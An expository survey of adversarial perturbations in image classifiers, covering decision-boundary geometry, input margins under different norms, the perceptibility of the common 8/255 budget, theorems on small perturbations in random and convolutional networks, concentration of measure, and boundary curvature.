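# Decision-boundary geometry of deep networks and the size of adversarial perturbations

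## Decision boundaries, margins and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these perturbations most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A network that recognises a panda can label the same photograph "gibbon" after a change that a viewer barely notices. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) write that such a change exists for virtually any image and any network.

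A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label. A perturbation succeeds when it moves an image across the border of its region, so the closer the image is to the border, the smaller the perturbation can be. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that current mathematics offers no closed-form description of these regions for most deep networks in use, so researchers have to search for the border or prove limits on where it can lie.

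### Images as points, and the borders between labels

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 32 × 32 pixels with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 1/255. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the image is a single point x in a 3,072-dimensional space. A perturbation r is an arrow from x to another point, x + r.

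The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logit. Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class k. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but it keeps their order, so the predicted label is simply the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. For an image that currently has label i, the border with class j consists of the points where

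$$F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0,$$

as long as no third class scores higher there. F is positive on the side of class i and negative on the side of class j.

The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature. The input margin is the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and it equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation (strictly, a perturbation of exactly that size produces a tie, and changing the label takes a slightly larger one). The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest at x. Doubling every logit doubles the logit margin but doesn't move the decision boundary, so a large logit margin alone doesn't prove that the boundary is far away.

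### Four measures of length

A norm is a rule for measuring distance, and most work on images uses one of four. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not mathematically a norm, counts how many values changed.

The same perturbation can be long under one rule and short under another. For a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1:

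| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 values change by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 each | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The single altered value is the largest perturbation in the table under ℓ∞, about sixteen times the size of the change to the whole picture, but the smallest under ℓ1, where the change to the whole picture is nearly 200 times as large. "The smallest perturbation" therefore has no meaning unless the norm is specified. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) illustrates this on VGG-19, a convolutional network. Minimising a norm close to ℓ1 concentrated the perturbation on a few pixels, and moving towards ℓ∞ spread it over all of them.

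Perturbations of the same length in one norm can be concentrated in a few values or spread over many. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports an ℓ1 attack on ResNet-50, another convolutional network, that succeeded on 89.43% of images from the large ImageNet collection. When the change to any single value was capped at 4/255, the attack still succeeded on 85.51%. Most of its successes therefore seem not to have needed large changes at a few points.

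### The distance to a flat boundary

In one case the input margin has an exact formula. Suppose F is linear, $F(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight in w for each pixel value. The boundary is then a flat sheet, a hyperplane. Adding r changes F by $w \cdot r$, so a perturbation reaches the boundary when $w \cdot r = -F(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of given length can do:

$$|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_q \, \|r\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

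The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The left side has to equal |F(x)|, so no perturbation shorter than $|F(x)| / \|w\|_q$ can reach the boundary. A well-chosen r attains this length, which makes it the distance:

$$\text{input margin} = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The dual of the ℓ2 norm is ℓ2 itself. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight.

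Franceschi and colleagues prove the ℓ∞ case geometrically. The points within a given ℓ∞ distance of x form a cube. As the cube grows and first touches the hyperplane, the points of contact include a corner. This corner corresponds to a perturbation that moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. In the ℓ1 case, the best perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the nearest boundary point for every norm from p = 1 upwards and credits the result to Melachrinoudis (1997).

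For a linear F with 3,072 inputs, weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and F(x) = 0.6, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. The ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is therefore 0.6 / 30.72, or about 0.0195, which is about five levels out of 255. The Euclidean length of w is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.554, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.6 / 0.554, or about 1.08. The ℓ1 distance is 0.6 / 0.01 = 60. The same perturbation gives all three distances. It moves each input value by 0.0195 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, and it is the shortest in all three norms only because the weights have equal size. Raising a single weight to 0.6 while keeping F(x) the same reduces the ℓ1 distance from 60 to 1, but the ℓ∞ distance only from 0.0195 to 0.0192.

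The formula does not account for the limits of the pixel range. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that work on images usually adds the condition that every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This condition can lengthen the shortest perturbation but cannot shorten it. In the example with equal weights, no pixel value can change by more than 1, so an ℓ1 change of 60 must be spread over at least 60 values.

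With more than two classes, the calculation is repeated for each other class, and the smallest result is the input margin. The nearest border need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit, since a class with a lower logit may have a steeper F. In a deep network F is not linear, but Franceschi and colleagues show that where the boundary is nearly flat around its closest point, the gradient of F at that point (the list of its slopes, one per pixel value) can be used in place of w. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the boundary's curvature.

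### Norms and what people see

Researchers keep perturbations small because they want changes that a person would overlook, and they use the norm to estimate how noticeable a change is. The norm is a poor estimate in some simple cases. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a slight rotation or shift of a photograph is almost invisible but has a large norm because it alters a great many pixel values. The paper also notes that a change with a small norm can remove an important edge and alter what people see.

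Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether pixel norms match human vision. If a norm did, all just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same length in that norm. Participants increased a change to one of three photographs until they could just notice it, and the analysis kept the 42 out of 68 who passed attention checks. On the panda photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the median ℓ1 length of a just-noticeable change was 8,928 for scattered coloured dots and 1,068,581 for a perturbation from a standard attack. On the cat photograph, people noticed a small central rectangle at an ℓ∞ size of 35 and a large rectangle at 12.

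One comparison in that experiment is evidence against all such norms as measures of what people notice. The researchers changed 288 red values by an equal amount, either at random places or around the cat's eyes. For a given step, the two changes have the same length under every such norm, but viewers noticed the scattered one at a median of 62 levels and the one around the eyes at 37. This mismatch probably carries over to other settings, but the thresholds may not, because the experiment used only three photographs and let participants flip back to the original, which a real inspector often cannot do.

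Some distances match human perception better than pixel norms do. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, a learned distance that compares two images through the internal responses of a trained network, and found a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements of adversarial images. However, Sen and colleagues had found a poor fit for another distance taken from a deep network, so a good match on one set of changes may not extend to another. Pixel norms remain widely used, although *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes their relation to perception as "not straightforward". Part of the reason is habit. Sen and colleagues looked at 27 much-cited papers that used pixel norms and found that half did so because earlier papers had. Norms are also practical, because they define a set of images precisely enough to search it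 or prove things about it.

### Two kinds of attack, and the budget of 8/255

An attack is an algorithm that computes perturbations. It has two conflicting aims, to make the classifier score a wrong label well above the rest and to change the image only slightly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks by how they balance these aims. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack raises the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, as far as it can with a perturbation no larger than a given size ε.

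On the linear example the difference is easy to see. An ideal minimum-norm attack under ℓ∞ moves each value by 0.0195 and stops at the boundary, where F is zero. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, moves each value by the full 0.0314 and drives F from 0.6 down to about −0.36, well inside the wrong region. Fixed-budget attacks usually end on the edge of the allowed set in this way, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains, because they spend the entire budget. The length of such a perturbation reveals only that the input margin is no larger than ε. (Some minimum-norm attacks can also go past the border on purpose, by an amount that a confidence parameter κ sets.)

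For fixed-budget attacks, testers report the share of images on which the attack succeeds, or its complement, the robust accuracy. For minimum-norm attacks, they report the mean or median perturbation size. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) stresses that testers can use minimum-norm results to calculate robust accuracy at any budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives it at only one.

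Accuracy can fall very steeply as the perturbation budget grows. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets. Its accuracy fell from 91.67% on clean images to 39.15% at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255, 0.04% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. More than half of all test images were therefore correctly classified but had an input margin of at most 1/255. A test at 8/255 alone would not have shown how small these margins were.

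The customary ℓ∞ budget for colour images is 8/255, a convention that nobody derived from human vision. It allows every pixel value to move by eight levels, about 3% of the range. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, justifies such a budget on the grounds that the change should be imperceptible, as in Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 definition, and should not alter the true label. It adopts 8/255 for most of its datasets as "similar to all previous works" and cuts the budget to 3/255 for grayscale images of tissue.

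Tests with viewers give it uneven support. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people a clean and an altered example, then asked them to judge whether pictures of birds had been altered. People did poorly at the smallest perturbation sizes, but they identified most altered images from 4/255 upwards and more than 80% at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that take both images and text, reports much lower detection rates of 27.4% at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In another test at 16/255, participants had to choose the 20 most altered of 40 images, all of them adversarial. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These percentages compare the attacks with each other and are not detection rates, but they show that visibility can vary widely at the same ℓ∞ budget.

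A change of 8/255 is modest when measured by LPIPS. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found a mean LPIPS distance of 0.067 for such a change, close to the 0.074 of a harmless two-pixel crop and well above the 0.006 of a near-lossless JPEG copy. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has mean distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and its makers decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a change of 16 levels as barely detectable on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, and the class as hard to recognise at 30.

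The assumption that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged is also less secure than it looks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations within 8/255 that fooled one unusual defence "not infrequently" pushed human perception the same way. The observation is preliminary and concerns one type of model. If it holds more widely, some of the images that testers count as failures at 8/255 have become ambiguous.

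### How large a change, and how certain the answer

*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) lists the control of perturbation size among the field's open challenges. Drawing on a 2019 review by Zhang and Li, it explains that a perturbation must be large enough to fool the network but small enough to be imperceptible. A usable size therefore lies between the input margin and the size at which a viewer notices the change. No single ε can be right for every image, because the input margin differs from image to image and is unknown in advance for a deep network, and the size at which a change becomes noticeable depends on its shape and on the viewer.

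This practical complaint involves two separate questions. An attacker or tester wants to know how large a perturbation is needed to change the classification of this particular input. The length of any successful perturbation is an upper limit on the input margin, but a failed search doesn't establish a lower limit, because a better search might have succeeded. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the exact problem as intractable in general, given the shape of the function and the number of dimensions, so attacks use approximate solutions.

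A defender who wants a guarantee needs a lower limit on the input margin. This limit is a certified radius, within which a proof rules out every perturbation that would change the label, including those that no attack has tried. For a linear classifier, the upper and lower limits both equal $|F(x)| / \|w\|_q$. For a deep network, they usually differ, and the true input margin lies between them.

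## Why a small perturbation is enough in high dimensions

A flat boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of $|F(x)| / \|w\|_2$ from an image $x$, so the image has a small input margin when its score $F(x)$ is small compared with the length of the weight vector $w$. In thousands of dimensions, this is normal for weights with no particular relation to the image. Below, $\|\cdot\|$ without an index is the ℓ2 norm.

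### A flat boundary with random weights

Consider a classifier with two classes, $F(x) = w \cdot x$, whose label depends on the sign of F. Suppose that each of the d weights comes independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a fixed image x, the score adds up d positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, and the result is Gaussian with standard deviation $s\|x\|$. The length of w adds up squares, which cannot cancel, and comes to about $s\sqrt{d}$. The input margin is therefore

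$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} \approx |Z| \, \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where Z is a standard Gaussian number, usually between −2 and 2. The scale s drops out because it multiplies the score and the length of w alike.

$\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is the root-mean-square pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image with a value of 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, and its typical input margin under random weights is about 0.5, less than 2% of that length. Under ℓ∞, the sum of the absolute weights (about $0.8sd$) replaces $\|w\|$, and the typical distance is about 0.011, or three levels out of 255.

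For this classifier, a much shorter perturbation will usually fail. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use the same example to argue that a constant multiple of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is essentially the smallest distance that a general theorem could guarantee.

The boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, so when w is random, the image x lies almost inside that hyperplane and its margin is small. If w pointed exactly along x, the boundary would be at the full distance $\|x\|$. Training aligns the weights with the image to some extent, so the random case is only a baseline for trained classifiers.

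### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect pixel by pixel. An image file with eight bits per value discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes of that size. A linear classifier does react, because it adds them all up. If every value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score grows by

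$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \, d \, \bar{w},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average absolute weight. The ℓ∞ length of this perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows in proportion to d.

If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, then changing every input value by 1/255, with signs that match the weights, moves the score by 0.12. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.002, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

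To show that the label changes, the argument must also assume that the score grows more slowly with the dimension d than the effect of the perturbation does. With random weights, the score grows only as √d while the perturbation's effect grows as d, so the effect easily exceeds the score. If the weights line up with the image, both grow as d, and the perturbation may not change the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to extreme non-linearity. Designers favour units that behave almost linearly because they are easy to train. If this argument is right, an attack that treats the network as linear should work. Their fast gradient sign method does this by computing the gradient of the loss once and shifting each pixel by ε in the direction given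 by the sign of its gradient entry.

For a linear classifier, the method is exact. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a deep network built from piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST images. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1.

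These changes are not tiny. A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the MNIST pixel range, which Goodfellow and colleagues defend by saying that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 step was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values. The results support the claim that a linear approximation finds damaging directions, but the step sizes make them weaker evidence that imperceptible steps in those directions are enough. The paper's evidence for imperceptible steps is its well-known picture of a panda, altered by 0.007 per pixel.

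Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart lie in different regions, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more regions over a given distance than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The finding does rule out exact linearity along the path of the attack. However, a path can cross many regions while the slope changes little overall, in which case the adding-up argument still holds.

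### Deep networks before training

Before training, a deep network's weights are random. The network is nonlinear but has not yet adapted to any data, which makes it a natural case for proofs.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The units used the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They assumed Gaussian weights and layers that each have far fewer units than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input $x$ of dimension $d$, they proved that following the gradient changes the sign of the output within a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows.

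Shamir and colleagues proved earlier that changing a few input values is enough to fool a ReLU network, but their theorem set no limit on the size of each change. In a linear example from Daniely and Schacham, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, no weight exceeds $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the score is at least 1. An attacker who alters only a fixed number of values must change at least one of them by order $\sqrt{d}$ to flip the score's sign, which puts that value far outside the permitted range.

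Later work relaxed the conditions on width. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough in two-layer networks. The result covers ReLU networks with more hidden units than inputs, which the 2020 theorem had excluded, and networks with smooth activations, provided that the number of hidden units grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of inputs. According to Daniely and Mehalel, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri then replaced the 2020 theorem's requirement of shrinking layers with a very mild one. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the width conditions and proved that the length of a successful perturbation, relative to the length of the input, tends to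 zero as $d$ grows.

All of these theorems concern fully connected networks, but image classifiers are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size. Daniely proved in 2025 that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, without any restriction on width. He and Mehalel later noted that the proof gave a larger distance than necessary and no method for finding the perturbation.

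### The theorem for convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel's theorem provides both the shorter distance and the method, but under stronger assumptions. It covers two-class networks with Gaussian weights at the usual scale for an untrained network and a fixed number of convolutional layers followed by one fully connected output. The number of channels (the values stored at each position) must not rise too steeply from layer to layer, though the proof allows it to double. It must also exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. The activation must be smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, and may be flat on one side of zero but not both. These conditions exclude ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, but allow its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

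Under these conditions, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. The length of the step depends on the number of layers and the activation but not on N, the total number of input values. If most of these values are not close to zero, $\|x\|$ is of order √N, so the step length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, which matches the distance for the random linear classifier.

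The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C:

- The output at x is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient at x has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Together, the bounds on the gradient guarantee a length of at least 2C/3 everywhere in the ball of radius 2a/C. Suppose the output is positive and we move downhill along the gradient for a distance of 2a/C. The output then falls by at least

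$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}.$$

It started at no more than a, so it ends at −a/3 or below, and the label has changed. This argument follows the gradient continuously. A slightly longer one shows that a single straight step also works, because the gradient barely changes direction within the ball.

High dimension keeps the gradient nearly constant. The gradient's total length is roughly fixed and spread over a vast number of entries, so each entry is tiny. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by the product of the size of the largest gradient entry, the amount by which the convolutional layers can stretch a signal, and the change in the slopes of the activations. The largest entry shrinks towards zero as the image grows, while the other two factors stay bounded.

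Most of the new mathematics in Daniely and Mehalel's proof is used to bound how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input. Written as a matrix, such a layer is enormous and repeats the same weights throughout, so standard results on random matrices do not apply directly. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition to split the signal into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the matrix breaks into many small blocks. They bound each block by standard methods and then show that all the bounds are likely to hold at once.

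The theorem describes how the distance scales, but its constants are far too loose to predict the distance for a real image. With a single convolutional layer and the most favourable activation, the constants in the proof allow a step of up to about 15,000, while a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of at most about 55. The condition on channels also rules out ordinary photographs, which have three. One failure probability in the proof is $2Pte^{-0.005k}$, where P is the number of positions, t the number of layers and k the smallest number of channels. For the 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image, this drops below 1 only when k exceeds about 1,500. A more careful proof might improve these numbers greatly, but as it stands the theorem applies to very large inputs with many channels.

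The proof also assumes random weights, whereas training chooses weights that depend on the images. Training can raise the output at those images, reduce the gradient around them, or make the gradient change faster, and any of these would invalidate a step of the proof. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, although training isn't guaranteed to find it. The theorems therefore show that these architectures have small margins by default, but not that the margins stay small after training.

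Daniely and Schacham provide a small piece of evidence that trained networks often have adversarial perturbations on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, after rescaling each image to length $\sqrt{784} = 28$ so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equals 1. Gradient descent found adversarial perturbations only a few units long for most of the 1,000 images tested. The agreement is encouraging, but they tested only one easy dataset and one ordinary training method.

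### Random noise against worst-case perturbations

A network that a tiny adversarial perturbation can fool often tolerates much larger random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) derived the size of this gap and analyzed the cases between adversarial and random noise.

In the linear case, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary lies along w, and its length is the input margin ρ. A random unit vector v typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along w, so reaching the boundary in the direction v takes a distance of about ρ√d. With random weights, ρ is itself about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so random noise has to be about as long as the image.

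Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who may choose the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of dimension m. We can think of this as having m random patterns to mix in any proportions. The best choice is the shadow, or projection, of w on the subspace, and this shadow has a length of about $\|w\|\sqrt{m/d}$. The required distance becomes

$$\rho_m \approx \rho \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

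Setting m = 1 gives random noise (if we allow both v and −v), and m = d gives the worst-case perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, the factor is about 55 for m = 1 and 5.5 for m = 100. Controlling 1% of the dimensions gives a factor of 10 for an image of any size, so a perturbation can be almost entirely random and still fairly short.

Individual cases follow the formula more closely when m is large. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that are close to the formula once m reaches about 250. For m = 1 the bounds are necessarily wide, because a single random direction may point towards the boundary or run almost parallel to it.

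The same scaling holds for non-linear classifiers if the boundary between each relevant pair of classes has small enough curvature. The curvature must be smaller when m is smaller, because a perturbation in a nearly random direction has to travel further to reach the boundary. Over that longer distance, even a slight bend can move the boundary further away or closer by a larger amount.

To test the formula, Fawzi and colleagues estimated both distances on 1,000 images for each of four trained convolutional networks, drawing a new random subspace for every image. They divided the distance within the subspace by the unrestricted distance and multiplied the result by $\sqrt{m/d}$. A perfect fit would give 1. The table shows means and standard deviations for three of the five subspace sizes that they tried:

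| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/36 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

All the means are within 10% of the prediction. The spread is widest for MNIST at d/100, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions. These networks had been trained, so the result doesn't depend on random weights, and it suggests that their boundaries are fairly flat over the distances involved. Both distances came from an approximate attack, so the test can check their ratio but not either length. The measurements also stop at d/100, so they do not directly check the factor of √d for purely random noise. For that case the paper gives one example, a photograph of a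 cauliflower that VGG-F labelled "artichoke" after each of three perturbations. The random noise was plainly visible, but the best mixture of ten random patterns was much less visible.

The idea can also work when the subspace is not strictly random. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d about 228 times m. Adding a faint combination of these words to a photograph of a flowerpot made the network classify it as a pineapple, without visibly changing the photograph.

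A test with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the input margin. If a CIFAR-10 image keeps its label under typical random noise of a given length, a perturbation about 55 times shorter may still change it. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples. Training on gradient-sign examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

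### Concentration of measure

In the arguments above, small margins come from the classifier. Other researchers have traced them to the data, using a property of high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to any given equator. As a result, nearly every point on the sphere is close to any region that covers a sizeable fraction of it.

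Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which this geometry is exact in *Adversarial Spheres*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point belongs to. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

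Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian number stays below with probability 1 − μ. The proof asks how to arrange the errors so that they are as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement is a single round cap at one pole. In high dimensions, even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

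In 500 dimensions, a network with an error rate of 1% can have an average distance to the nearest error of at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks of three kinds, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and measured the error rate and average distance during training. The average distance was always close to the largest that the geometry allows.

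The limit assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the data cover the sphere evenly. The first assumption does not always hold, even here. A simpler network with squared activations, trained on unlimited points, separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. The same network trained on only a million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points but did have adversarial examples.

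Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, relaxed the second assumption. They considered images in the cube of all pixel values between 0 and 1 and let each class have any distribution whose density stays below some maximum U, where U = 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random image is either misclassified or has an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε, with probability at least

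$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is above 99.9%, although the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube has length 55. The result holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

The guarantee then depends on U, and real images are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube. Suppose a class filled a smaller cube with sides a tenth as long. In 3,072 dimensions, U would be 10 to the power 3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 33. The smaller cube's diagonal is only 5.5, so the guarantee would be useless. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also find that on the cube their bounds are weak for ℓ∞, the norm used for the customary 8/255 budget.

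Their experiments separate the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the spread of the data. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b² but adds no information. They prove that the best achievable ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image, so the enlarged problem is no harder in relative terms. Yet ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, which uses perturbed images as training examples, the distance needed to fool the networks did grow roughly with b, so the higher dimension had not made the fragility unavoidable.

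MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have almost the same dimension as CIFAR-10 images (3,136 and 3,072), and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to fool than the MNIST ones, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which corresponds to a smaller U.

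Gilmer and colleagues tested their own explanation on MNIST and found that it did not carry over. They drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, cutting off 1% of them. The average distance from a digit to the cut-off region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. For an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues, with an error rate of 1.4%, it was an estimated 5.0. A 1% error rate alone therefore doesn't force the distances on MNIST to be as small as those of ordinary networks. The cut-off region isn't the error set of any real classifier, though, so this doesn't prove that a network could reach 6.59.

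Daniely and Schacham object more generally to explanations based only on the data. They argue that people recognise images without being fooled by these perturbations, so the interesting cases are those in which a robust classifier exists but the trained network is not robust. For photographs, it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the data. Shafahi and colleagues note that the exact distribution of real images is unknowable, and so is the limit it sets on robustness for a particular dataset.

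## How the boundary curves near an input

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, whereas the formula for a linear classifier's input margin requires a flat boundary and the √(d/m) law for random subspaces requires a nearly flat one. Once we know the boundary point nearest to an image, the curvature around that point doesn't change the input margin, but it does change the distance to the boundary in other directions.

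### Measuring curvature

Let z be a point on the boundary between an image's own class i and another class j, so that $F(z) = f_i(z) - f_j(z) = 0$. The gradient $\nabla F(z)$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the region of class i. The directions perpendicular to the gradient form the tangent plane, which is the best flat approximation to the boundary at z.

Suppose we leave z along the tangent plane, in a direction v of length 1, and travel a small distance t. The slope of F in this direction is zero, so the change in F comes from its second derivatives, which the Hessian matrix H collects:

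$$F(z + tv) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, v^T H v.$$

If this value is negative, we have already entered the region of class j, so the boundary must have bent back towards the image's side of the tangent plane. To return to it we move along the gradient, and the distance is the drop in F divided by the length of the gradient. The normal curvature in the direction v is this distance divided by t²/2:

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^T H v}{\|\nabla F(z)\|}.$$

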